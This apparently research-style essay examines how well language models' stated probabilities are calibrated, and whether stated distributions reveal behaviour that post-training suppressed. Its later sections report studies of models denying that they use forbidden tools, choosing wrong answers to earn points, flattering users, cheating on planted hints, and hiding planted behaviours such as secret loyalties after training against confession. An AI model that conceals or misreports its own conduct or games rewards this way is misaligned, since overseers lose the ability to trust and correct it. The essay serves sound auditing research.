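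Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Turkey?" with Ankara at 80% and Istanbul at 20%. If 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right, it is calibrated about correctness at that level. But if it says Ankara in all 500 runs of the direct prompt, 80% is 20 points too low as a forecast of its own answers. And if 55% of people in a survey say Istanbul, 20% is 35 points too low as an estimate of what people say.

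The opposite can happen with "Name a tree". A stated 31% for oak matches the share of undergraduates who answered oak, but it is 69 points too low as the probability that oak is a correct answer, which is 100%.

A researcher can check the probabilities a model states for its own responses with a single prompt, by sampling many responses to it. Checking the probabilities it states for an answer being correct requires many questions, because the right answer to a single question, such as Ankara for the capital of Turkey, is the same every time.

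The word "confidence" alone doesn't specify which event a prompt is about. One version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt asks for a "confidence" score but defines it as "how representative or typical this response is", whereas most people would take it to mean the chance that an answer is right.

When base models answer factual questions without reasoning first, the frequency of an answer is usually close to its chance of being correct, so one number can estimate both. Post-training can make them differ. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares stated probabilities with the frequencies of sampled answers as estimates of correctness. The frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident than the stated probabilities for GPT-5.4-nano. By definition, the frequencies match how often the model gives each answer, up to sampling error, so they are overconfident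 only about whether the answers are correct.

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof et al., 2026) found that current models couldn't describe their own distribution of answers, either by reasoning about it or after fine-tuning. They could summarise it faithfully when the prompt included several of their sampled answers.

### Three scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration directly. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's average stated probability with the share of its events that happened:

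ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |share that happened − average stated probability|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a model gets four of five easy questions and two of five hard ones right. The table shows how different confidence levels would score.

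| Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.23 |

In the second row, the stated probability is always the average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier and log scores are both worse for this row than for the first, while ECE is the same for both.

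The third row is 15 points overconfident on every question but separates easy questions from hard ones. It does better than the constant 60% on the Brier score but slightly worse on the log score, because the log score penalises 95% confidence in a wrong answer more heavily.

The same thing happens with draws. A flat list of the 50 US states gives each one 2%, which is also the states' average share of the mentions. The flat list therefore has an ECE of 0, even though its KL divergence from the text counts is over three times as large as that of Claude's stated distribution.

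ECE also depends on the bins. If the model stated 40% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones, one wide bin would give an ECE of 0, because the average confidence and the average accuracy are both 60%. Separate bins would give 0.40.

### Scoring a distribution with single draws

The log and Brier scores also work for whole distributions. Let p be the reference, q the stated distribution and y a response drawn from the reference. The log score is −ln q(y). The Brier score is

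Σ (q(i) − [i = y])²

where the sum runs over all responses and the bracket is 1 for the response that was drawn and 0 for the others. (With two outcomes, this is twice the yes-or-no Brier score in the table.)

Averaging over draws from the reference gives

expected log score = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

expected Brier score = 1 − Σ p² + Σ (p − q)²

In each line, the first part depends only on the reference and is the best possible score. For the log score, the rest is the KL divergence from the reference to the stated distribution, and for the Brier score, it is the squared Euclidean distance between them. Both are zero only when q equals p.

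Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. A model can't improve its expected score by stating anything other than the reference distribution.

In the newspaper example (50% daily, 30% weekly, 15% monthly and 5% never), a model that states 25% for each answer has an expected log score of 1.386. The best possible score is 1.142, and the difference of 0.24 is the KL divergence. The model's expected Brier score is 0.750 and the best possible is 0.635. The difference of 0.115 is the squared distance between the stated and true distributions.

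A researcher can compare two stated distributions fairly without first estimating the reference distribution. The researcher scores both on each draw from the reference, then averages each one's scores. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the part that depends only on the reference. One answer per question is enough if there are many questions, which helps when each person answers only once or when samples are expensive.

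The comparison still needs enough draws in total. With 100 answers to the newspaper question, the average difference in log score between the even split and the true distribution would be about 0.24, with a standard error of 0.06.

Total variation distance, by contrast, rewards collapse when a researcher treats each single draw as the whole reference. The distance is then 1 − q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model states for the drawn answer y, and lower is better. It averages 0.635 for a model that states the true newspaper distribution and 0.50 for one that states "daily" at 100%.

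One draw per question shows which of two distributions is closer to the reference, but not how close either one is, because the best possible score is unknown. Two independent draws per question are enough to estimate the best possible Brier score, because the share of pairs that match estimates Σ p², which determines that score.

The formulas are the same for both kinds of calibration. If y is the correct answer, the score measures beliefs about what is true. If y is a response from the model or a survey, the score measures how well the stated probabilities predict responses from that source.

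### Correlation with text frequencies

A later version of the verbalized sampling paper tests the stated probabilities on closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. According to Jhang, the test correlates each answer's stated probability with its frequency in a text corpus, so the target is how often an answer occurs rather than the probability that an event happens.

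A high correlation would show that, in more than one category, models state higher probabilities for answers that are more common in text. The probabilities could still be too high or too low. Suppose three answers have frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model states 41%, 31% and 29% (which total 101% because of rounding). The correlation is almost exactly 1, but the probability stated for the most common answer is 29 points too low. The log or Brier score would penalise that error.

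A few very common answers can also dominate the correlation, so a model could score high even if it orders the rare answers almost at random.

### Order and shape calibration

Banayeeanzade and colleagues use "calibration" in another way. They study next-token probabilities and define two properties, neither of which involves comparing a stated number with how often an event happens.

A model has order calibration if it ranks valid tokens above invalid ones. It has shape calibration if it spreads probability over the valid tokens instead of putting nearly all of it on a few. Qwen3.5-35B fails at order calibration because its ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens. With poor shape calibration, raising the temperature enough to reach the rarer valid tokens also gives a lot of probability to the long tail of invalid ones.

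A cutoff rule can separate errors in a model's ranking of tokens from errors in the shape of its probabilities. The rule is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, this rule produced only valid states and spread them evenly. The model's ranking was therefore right, and the collapse came from the shape of its probabilities. On random numbers, the rule wasn't enough because the ranking was also wrong.

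They also prove that adjusting the temperature cannot always make outputs both valid and diverse. Suppose the valid tokens all rank highest, but each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous token's. If nearly all the output has to be valid, each point where the model has a choice cuts the best achievable diversity by roughly half or more. After ten such points, the effective number of answers is at most about 0.1% of the number of valid answers.

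Under shape calibration, an even spread is ideal, so a model that exactly reproduced the RedPajama frequencies of the states would score only about 0.65 out of 1 on the diversity measure. But it would have the best possible expected log score against draws from those frequencies.

### Distributions compared with single confidence numbers

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* provides the best evidence on how well stated distributions estimate correctness. Models reasoned step by step, then gave one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability each, or a distribution over all plausible answers. The distribution had to sum to 1 and, for open questions, include "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

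The paper used three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, and two tests with open answers. These are the average Brier scores:

| Model | Multiple choice, one confidence | Multiple choice, distribution | Open answers, one confidence | Open answers, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.247 | 0.609 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.512 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.178 | 0.301 | 0.215 |
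| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.163 | 0.288 | 0.210 |

The two-guess method always scored in between. The distribution did much better than the single number for every model, with little change in accuracy.

Part of the improvement comes from correcting extreme overconfidence, which stating the same suitable confidence for every question would also do. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the tests, GPT-4.1 scored 0.559 with a single confidence and 0.309 with a distribution. Its accuracy with the distribution was 40%, so stating 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Choosing that constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but its better score shows that the model's stated probabilities weren't yet useful on this test. On MMLU-Pro, a broader and easier test, GPT-4.1's distributions scored 0.124, better than the 0.159 from stating its average accuracy every time.

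These comparisons use only the probability of the top answer. The paper also scores Qwen3-4B's entire distributions with the multiclass Brier score, which ranges from 0 (best) to 2. The model scored 1.190 on MedXpertQA, and 0.387 and 0.452 on the two easier tests. Giving each of k options the same probability always scores 1 − 1/k, which is below 1, so the model would have done better on MedXpertQA that way.

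Stating a distribution sometimes gave worse calibration than stating a single confidence. On MedQA, a medical test that strong models find fairly easy, DeepSeek-V3's ECE was 0.029 with a single confidence and 0.096 with a distribution, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.053 to 0.073. GPT-4.1 got 94% of these questions right, so stating 100% every time would give an ECE of only 0.06. It must therefore have been underconfident on at least some questions when it stated a distribution. Considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, but on easy questions it can reduce confidence too far.

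The result was worst on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution raised its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298 and lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67%. The paper's explanation is that a mathematical derivation usually leads to one answer, so the model has no natural set of alternatives to weigh. That seems plausible, although the lower accuracy suggests that asking for several answers also interfered with solving the problem.

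Training removed this disadvantage. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for that answer. If the probabilities didn't sum to 1, the reward was −1. After training, the distribution format had a Brier score of 0.201 on OlympiadBench, compared with 0.225 for a model trained with the same kind of reward to state a single confidence.

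Comparisons with token probabilities are harder to interpret. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) point out that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed and varied how they measured the scores. That choice can change whether stated or token confidence looks better calibrated.

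### Totals that don't reach 1

If only one answer can be correct, the probabilities shouldn't sum to more than 100%. Models often break this rule when a prompt doesn't mention it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* illustrates the problem with two guesses whose probabilities add up to 110%.

Stated probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. If a prompt asks for the chance that each of three trees is a correct answer to "Name a tree", the right numbers are 100%, 100% and 100%. If it asks for the chance that a single draw produces each tree, the total can't exceed 100%.

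Researchers should check that the stated probabilities sum to 100% before using the log score, which depends only on the probability stated for the response that occurred. A model that stated 100% for every response would get a perfect log score of 0. The Brier score for several outcomes would penalise the 100% stated for each response that did not occur.

Researchers can instruct the model to make its probabilities sum to 1, or they can rescale its numbers with software. With GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice tests, leaving out the instruction raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.136 to 0.223. Rescaling those numbers with software lowered the ECE to 0.109, so much of the benefit of a stated distribution seems to come from making the numbers sum to 1.

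On open questions, however, rescaling lowered the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 73% to 67%. It also improved calibration only on the harder tests. On those, models gave several answers similar numbers, so dividing by their large total lowered the confidence in the top answer, which happened to bring it closer to the models' low accuracy.

When the stated probabilities add up to less than 1 because the list of answers is incomplete, an entry for all other answers can hold the remaining probability. This entry also keeps the log score from becoming infinite when an unlisted answer comes up. In the paper, removing "None of the above" from the prompt for open questions raised GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.100 to 0.126 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.331 to 0.501.

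Jhang asked for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, and rescaled any set of weights with a positive total. The study also recorded whether each original total fell between 0.95 and 1.05. Without that record, rescaling would hide how often a model failed to produce a distribution.

### Round numbers

Jhang cites earlier work in which stated confidences were mostly multiples of 5% and mostly between 80% and 100%. Rounding to multiples of 5% matters more for a distribution than for a single confidence. If every nonzero probability is at least 5%, a list that sums to 1 can include at most 20 answers, so a distribution over the 50 US states would give at least 30 of them zero. Wyoming would get either 5%, which is far too much, or nothing.

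Models sometimes round less than this. The probabilities for the five coffee jokes in Zhang and colleagues' example included 0.12 and 0.07. But even rounding to the nearest 1% would turn a true probability of 0.2% into zero, which would add almost nothing to the expected Brier score but make the expected log score infinite.

Asking a model for several weighted estimates and averaging them makes extreme numbers less common. Across 15 combinations of model and settings in Jhang's experiments, averaging five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The models judged statements with no known correct probabilities, so the experiments can't show whether the less extreme numbers were more accurate.

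Coarse confidence values also limit how finely a threshold can separate predictions. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a system that discards its least confident predictions. When it discarded 23.6% of predictions, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, it had to discard 39.7%, because many predictions shared the same confidence and no threshold could separate them.

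The paper solves this by averaging all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model has a 50% chance of writing "80", a 30% chance of writing "85" and a 20% chance of writing "90", the result is 83.5. Compared with using the written numbers alone, this improved the paper's main measure by 2.3 points; that measure tracks accuracy as the system discards more predictions. The method requires token log-probabilities but no extra runs.

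## Whether a stated distribution reveals suppressed behaviour

In an invented example, an aligned model states a 10% probability that it would praise a user's bad business plan. Its base model praises the plan in 12% of samples, and the aligned model praises it in 0.5% of repeated runs. When a researcher makes the aligned model answer immediately with one word, "praise" or "criticise", the tokens for "praise" have a probability of 2%. In a survey, 35% of people say they would praise the plan.

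| Reference | Rate | TV | KL (nats) | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model samples | 12% | 0.02 | 0.002 | The stated figure recovers what training hid |
| Answer tokens | 2% | 0.08 | 0.051 | The model overstates fivefold how likely it is to pick this answer |
| Repeated samples | 0.5% | 0.095 | 0.085 | The model overstates its own conduct twentyfold |
| Survey | 35% | 0.25 | 0.227 | The model greatly underestimates how many people would do it |

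All four conclusions use the same stated figure of 10%. The base model fits it best, but the fit is weak evidence if nobody chose that reference in advance. If the stated figure had been equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 40%, someone who accepted a match within two points of any of the four references would have found one 30% of the time.

The base model's rate is also uncertain. If the 12% came from 100 samples, its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 20%, so a stated rate of 7% or 19% would have been consistent with it too.

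### The inference

To read the 10% as a sign of suppressed flattery, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Training lowered the behaviour's rate.
2. The stated probability is higher than the rate in the model's own samples.
3. The stated probability follows the base model, and not what the model knows about people, text or AI systems in general.
4. What the base model does is still a disposition of the aligned model, meaning that the aligned model would do it under some realistic conditions.

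Samples from the two models can test the premises about rates, but they can't show where the 10% came from or whether the aligned model would still flatter anyone in other circumstances.

### Did training make the behaviour rarer?

A base model usually needs a different prompt from an aligned one, and the change of prompt can itself produce a difference in behaviour. If the prompt looks like a chat transcript, the base model may imitate a flattering assistant because its training data describes such assistants. The remedy is to give both models the same prompt with the same worked examples, then repeat the comparison with other examples. If the base model's rate ranges from 3% to 20% across these sets of examples, training probably did lower it to the aligned model's 0.5%, but a stated 10% can no longer be matched to a specific base-model rate.

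Training against a behaviour doesn't always reduce it. He et al. tried to stop models from following planted hints with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. They rewarded right answers and penalised the planted ones. This lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 70.3% to 6.6%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 71.9% to 74.8%, but the same method lowered it to 1.3% when the model was first trained on examples of honest answers.

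Refusals can also create an apparent change, because they affect which answers a researcher counts. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter, plainer Korean, then tested it on questions about social groups that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the right response was "unknown". The restyled models chose an answer other than "unknown" 0.82 percentage points more often than the original model. Models trained on the same prompts with unedited replies did so 1.53 points less often, although neither kind of training was meant to affect this.

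When training changes how often a model answers, the answers before and after come from different sets of questions. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions, and 120 of its answers follow a stereotype. After training, it declines 100 of those 200 questions, including 80 that used to get a stereotyped answer. Of the 100 answers that remain, 40 follow a stereotype, so the share has fallen from 60% to 40% even though the model hasn't changed any answer it still gives.

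Han therefore doesn't treat the share of stereotyped answers among answered questions as a measure of the model's underlying preference. The overall rate of stereotyped answers is the answer rate multiplied by that share, and in Han's experiments most of the change came from the answer rate. The shifts were small, and declining to guess isn't the same as refusing a harmful request. But refusals can remove many more answers than they did in Han's experiments, as when the smallest Llama 2 model that Wang and colleagues tested refused up to half of their opinion questions.

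The same problem could reverse a conclusion in the business-plan example. Suppose the aligned model declines to judge the plan in 95% of runs. The 0.5% of runs with praise are then 10% of the runs in which it gives a verdict, which matches the stated figure. If the model took the question to mean "if you gave a verdict, what would it be?", its stated figure would be correct, and the twentyfold overstatement would be a scoring error. Counting refusals as an outcome in both distributions avoids this.

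A model can also refuse to state a figure. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question from Blandfort and Pawar about its own record of using forbidden tools, but it answered when reasoning was turned on.

### Does the model state more than it does?

For penalised behaviour, the usual error is to state too low a rate. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to models and asked how often they would act in a certain way, the stated rates were on average 19 percentage points below the measured ones. The gap was 42 points for using forbidden tools under pressure, where every model gave the same flat denial for every scenario. Suppressed behaviour can't be inferred in such cases by looking for stated rates above the sampled ones.

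Describing misconduct more precisely can strengthen a model's denial of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated rate of choosing wrong answers for points averaged 75% when the description was vague, but 0% when the prompt spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer to earn points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average fell from 44% to 8%. Eliciting a stated distribution over kinds of misconduct requires naming or describing them, so the wording could determine the result.

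A model can answer a question about a single rate with "0". A distribution prompt asks what could happen and makes the model fill in a list, so the model may list behaviour it would otherwise deny. This format can also lead it to overstate that behaviour. If it writes probabilities in multiples of 5%, the smallest nonzero entry it can give is ten times a true rate of 0.5%. A request for ten possible behaviours can also produce ten entries whether or not the model would do all ten.

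A control for this is to include behaviours that neither the base model nor the aligned model ever shows, such as answering the business question in Latin. If the model states 8% for Latin, a stated 10% for praise is not evidence of suppressed behaviour. If it states 0.1% for Latin, the 10% for praise at least isn't a side effect of the format.

Changing the tone of the question doesn't reliably help either. Blandfort and Pawar asked it in slang and added that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick then stopped denying, in 9 of 23 scenarios, that it would use forbidden tools, and its answers correlated with its measured rates at about 0.47. The other models they tried gave only denials or noise in response to the same prompt.

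### Two list experiments

Social scientists use list experiments for questions that people don't want to answer honestly. One group sees a few harmless statements and another sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. This estimate assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others.

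*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The harmless list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The sensitive statement added to it was that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered 100 times without the sensitive statement and 100 times with it.

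Adding the statement about surveillance raised the count for all three models. Sonnet and Gemini also showed some agreement with the other three statements, while GPT-5's estimates for those were close to zero. Chupilkin also added a placebo, "The Sun rises in the West", which had no effect on any model's count, so they weren't just reporting higher numbers for longer lists.

The paper describes approval of surveillance as hidden in all three models, but Gemini and GPT-5 also gave approving answers when asked directly. Only Sonnet answered no to the direct question and yes in the list. For torture, discrimination and a nuclear strike, both Sonnet and Gemini showed agreement in the list but not in their direct yes-or-no answers.

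The list may not have uncovered anything the models were concealing. A model that knows basic facts will always count two of the harmless statements, so a count of three reveals that it agrees with the sensitive one. Human list experiments protect people because nobody knows how many harmless statements each person would have accepted, but that protection is missing here. The answers may differ only because the tasks differ. Counting acceptable statements in a list that includes "Two plus two equals five" may encourage a model to judge whether a claim is defensible, while a direct question may encourage it to take a moral position.

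The placebo can't rule this out because it is plainly false, so a model would leave it out in either format. A better placebo would be debatable but harmless, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified". If the list also raised agreement with that statement, the format would explain at least part of the effect.

Agreeing that surveillance is sometimes justified isn't a behaviour either. Even if the agreement was hidden, we don't know that training suppressed it, because Chupilkin tested no base models.

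Blandfort and Pawar ran a list experiment with a stricter target, the models' measured behaviour. Six smaller models reported how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, with and without a sensitive behaviour included, and the difference gave an estimated rate for each condition. The sensitive behaviours were abandoning correct answers, choosing wrong answers for points, breaking an airline's rules and using forbidden tools. Each estimate took 100 runs plus a shared control.

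The estimated rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured ones (interval −0.09 to +0.10), so deniability didn't bring out any useful self-knowledge. The test covered only the data used for choosing prompts and, because of the null result, was not extended to the larger models or the other evaluations. It used about half of all the prediction calls.

The two results don't contradict each other, because a list can change how often a model agrees with something without making its answers a better guide to its behaviour. The second experiment is more relevant to suppressed behaviour because it checked the answers against what the model did.

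### What does the stated figure follow?

Suppose a model states a higher rate of flattery than it shows, and the base model's rate is close to the stated figure. The match could still be a coincidence, because the stated figure may reflect how often people flatter each other or AI assistants' reputation for flattery. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested described AI assistants in general at least as well as they described themselves.

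The errors were also similar in size. A model's estimate of how often it abandons correct answers was 9 points too low on average. The average of the other models' estimates about themselves was 8 points too low, so a researcher could have got nearly the same figure without asking the model in question.

The results on self-prediction can't settle the matter, because they tested predictions of the aligned models' current behaviour. A model might predict that badly and still reproduce its base model's distribution, since verbalized sampling is supposed to work by generating typical text, not by self-observation. But if the model isn't observing itself, there is one less reason to trust the figure it states. The figure is then an estimate from text, which contains a lot of information about people and other AI systems.

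A stated distribution that matches the base model's behaviour can differ from one that matches what people write about assistants. For example, people might write that assistants flatter users all the time, so that a model asked for a percentage would output 40%, while the base model flatters in 12% of cases when it continues an actual conversation. The training text contains both the written claims and the conversations, but they lead to different figures.

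Four controls would help to separate the explanations:

| Control | If the 10% comes from the base model | If it comes from general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an unrelated model about its own behaviour | It states a figure near its own base model's rate | It also states about 10% |
| Ask the same model about AI assistants in general | Its answers about itself fit its base model better | Both sets of answers fit equally well |
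| Compare aligned models whose base models behave differently | The one with the higher base rate states the higher figure | Both state about the same figure |
| Add behaviours that neither version shows | It states almost nothing for them | It may state several per cent if they sound plausible |

Each of these needs to be tested on many behaviours, including some for which the base model, the survey and the text counts disagree. If a model states 7% about itself and 10% about assistants in general for a single behaviour, the difference may only be the favourable shift that Blandfort and Pawar found when they made the model the subject.

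When a model is asked to predict another named model's behaviour, its answer may partly reflect its own behaviour. On a knowledge test, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions and asked them to predict how a named model would score. The predictions correlated at 0.21 with the named model's scores and at 0.28 with the predicting model's own scores. How difficult the predicting model found the questions seems to have affected its predictions. This result came from the data used to choose prompts, and a related advantage disappeared in the final test.

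The comparison between base models is the strongest control. A researcher could strengthen it by continuing to pretrain two copies of one base model on different text, so that the first flatters in 12% of samples and the second in 3%, and then post-training both until each flatters in 0.5% of runs. The two models would then behave alike and would have been trained on almost the same text about people and AI systems. If the first states 10% and the second 3%, the stated figures carry information about the models' behaviour before post-training. The extra text should show flattery without discussing it, because a model could otherwise draw its stated figure from those descriptions.

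### Descriptions and demonstrations

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much that last precaution matters. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

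Before any training against confession, the models trained on demonstrations of the behaviours admitted them in about 9% of responses to test prompts, compared with about 51% for the models trained on documents describing them. Sheshadri and colleagues call the 9% a surprising case of introspection. Both groups had the behaviours, so a model's self-reports can depend heavily on whether its training data described its behaviour. The 9% is better evidence of self-knowledge because those models were trained only on examples.

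The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The more effective method used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and lowered the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. All the models still showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama did. If a model's stated distribution gives a behaviour 0%, training may have removed the admission but left the behaviour.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found a way to get better reports from models with planted behaviours. One model added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and another replied in French when the prompt contained a certain marker. Such models tend to answer questions about themselves with general claims that they are helpful and harmless.

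Their method compares the model's internal activity on the data that taught it the behaviour with its activity on ordinary prompts. The average difference is a direction that represents the behaviour. They then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to keep the activity close to that direction while the model describes itself. With the adapter, the models reported all seven planted behaviours. An earlier kind of adapter, trained once on many models with known behaviours, worked almost perfectly on some of the seven and not at all on others. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour that the model didn't have.

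So a model can contain information about its behaviour that its ordinary reports omit. This makes it more plausible that some prompt could elicit the information, but the successful method needed the fine-tuning data and access to the model's internals. The earlier adapter's failures also show the risk of false positives, since a detailed and consistent report can be completely wrong.

### Refusals under distribution prompts

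The most direct evidence on distribution prompts and penalised behaviour is a refusal test by Zhang and colleagues. The average refusal rate across six models was 98.2% with direct prompts, 97.5% with distribution prompts and 97.2% with plain list prompts. This means that, on average, a model didn't refuse about 6, 9 and 10 of the 353 requests, respectively. These differences are smaller than the spread the paper reports for each method, which is over a percentage point.

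This is small compared with the effect on poems, where a distribution prompt restored about 56% of the diversity that post-training had removed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often base models comply with the harmful requests, but suppose they comply 50% of the time. If a distribution prompt restored 56% of the compliance that post-training removed, the refusal rate would fall to about 71%.

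This fits the sharpening formula, which gives no reason to expect penalised behaviour to return along with lost variety. The poems are not evidence that distribution prompts can recover whatever training suppressed.

But the test measured whether models would produce harmful content, not the probability they would state for doing so. A model could refuse every request for instructions and still correctly state that its base model would have given them 50% of the time. The models may also have reacted to the harmful request itself before the format made any difference. A better test would ask for the probabilities of refusing, partly complying and fully complying, without asking for the harmful text, and compare them with how often each response occurs in samples from the base model.

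### Is the behaviour still there?

Even a stated figure that follows the base model perfectly might describe only how the model behaved before post-training. The base model and the aligned model have different weights, so the base model's 12% is not a fact about the aligned model. The usual reply is that post-training changes a model only superficially, so the aligned model can still produce the earlier behaviour.

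The results from He and colleagues partly support this reply. The researchers suppressed the planted behaviour in several ways, then trained the models further, either on the data that had taught the misbehaviour or on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, as a company might do to improve a model's abilities. Fine-tuning on good examples often left the behaviour easy to bring back, even when it had almost disappeared.

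The likely reason is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, as earlier work found. A model that has learned only to start well may continue badly if something gets it past the start. He and colleagues therefore developed a method that targets the middle of a response. They collect the model's bad responses, cut them off at random points and have the model continue from there, rewarding it if it recovers. In most settings, the behaviour returned least after this method. The cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B right after suppression was also lower, at 2.0% compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

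The new method didn't always last longest. Ordinary fine-tuning held up better when Qwen3-4B was retrained on a large amount of cheating data. So whether a suppressed behaviour is still there depends on the model and on how the developers suppressed it, and a current rate of a few per cent isn't enough to tell whether it remains.

A short period of fine-tuning produced these behaviours, and another suppressed them. A tendency that a base model learned from trillions of tokens might be harder to remove, but post-training a commercial model also involves far more data than the 1,000 examples here. The results apply to ordinary post-training only by analogy.

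The word "disposition" also needs a limit. If it covers anything that further training could produce, it covers almost everything, since *AuditBench* gave an ordinary Llama model 14 new behaviours with a few thousand conversations each. We should therefore compare the suppressed model with one that never had the behaviour. If 200 examples bring flattery back to 30% in the suppressed model but raise it to only 5% in a model that never flattered, the difference is a sign that some of the original disposition survived. If both reach 30%, the examples taught the behaviour from scratch.

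A researcher can also test for surviving behaviour without retraining the model or asking it about itself. They can force the first words of a flattering reply and measure how often the model keeps flattering, or remove the chat format so that the model continues plain text as a base model would. If the aligned model flatters in 11% of such continuations, that is more direct evidence than a stated 10%, although it doesn't show that ordinary users would ever see the flattery.

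Removing the chat format worked well in *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools for finding out which behaviour a model had. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if one was right. Its success rate was 35.5% with only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which wrote many different openings and had the model continue them as plain text, raised it to 58.0%.

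Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where the success rate was above 80%. The gain was modest for models trained on demonstrations and largely vanished after the stronger training against confession. Plain text may therefore have elicited what the models had read in the documents more than the behaviour they had learned.

### Testing on models whose behaviour is known

Researchers chose the behaviours in *AuditBench*, so a list that a model gives about itself can be checked against the truth. None of the study's 13 tool configurations involves asking a model for a distribution, but Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, so others can try it.

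A simple version of the test would be to ask all 56 models for the probability of each of the 14 behaviours. Four models have each behaviour and 52 don't, which gives 208 pairs per behaviour. If the model with the behaviour states the higher probability in clearly more than half of those pairs, the stated probabilities contain information about the particular model. General knowledge about AI systems can't produce that result, since all the models started from the same Llama model. The half trained on demonstrations would give more convincing evidence, because those models weren't trained on descriptions of their behaviour.

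Repeated sampling would be a poor reference for some of these models. One of them gives unusually enthusiastic feedback, but only to users who say they work at Anthropic. In a thousand runs with an ordinary user, the measured rate would be near zero, and a model that stated 10% would seem wrong. The agent found this behaviour by having the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers.

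Someone may miss the right behaviour even when a list includes it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored, misread or failed to separate from noise. The same could easily happen with a list that gives the planted behaviour a probability of 3% alongside 20 harmless ones.

*AuditBench* can test for hidden behaviour but not for suppressed behaviour, because its models still behave as they were trained to. The models that He and colleagues trained come closer to allowing a test for suppressed behaviour. A researcher could ask the suppressed version of GPT-OSS-20B how often it would follow a misleading hint. An answer near 6% would match its current behaviour, one near 70% would match the behaviour that training had suppressed, and one near 26% would match the original model, before it was taught to cheat. Asking the original model the same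 question would show whether the answer depends on the training.

Comparing suppression methods would provide a further test. Ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO left GPT-OSS-20B with nearly the same cheating rate, 5.9% and 6.6% respectively. If cheating returns faster in one of the two resulting models, and that model also states a higher probability of cheating, the stated probability would contain information that repeated sampling missed.
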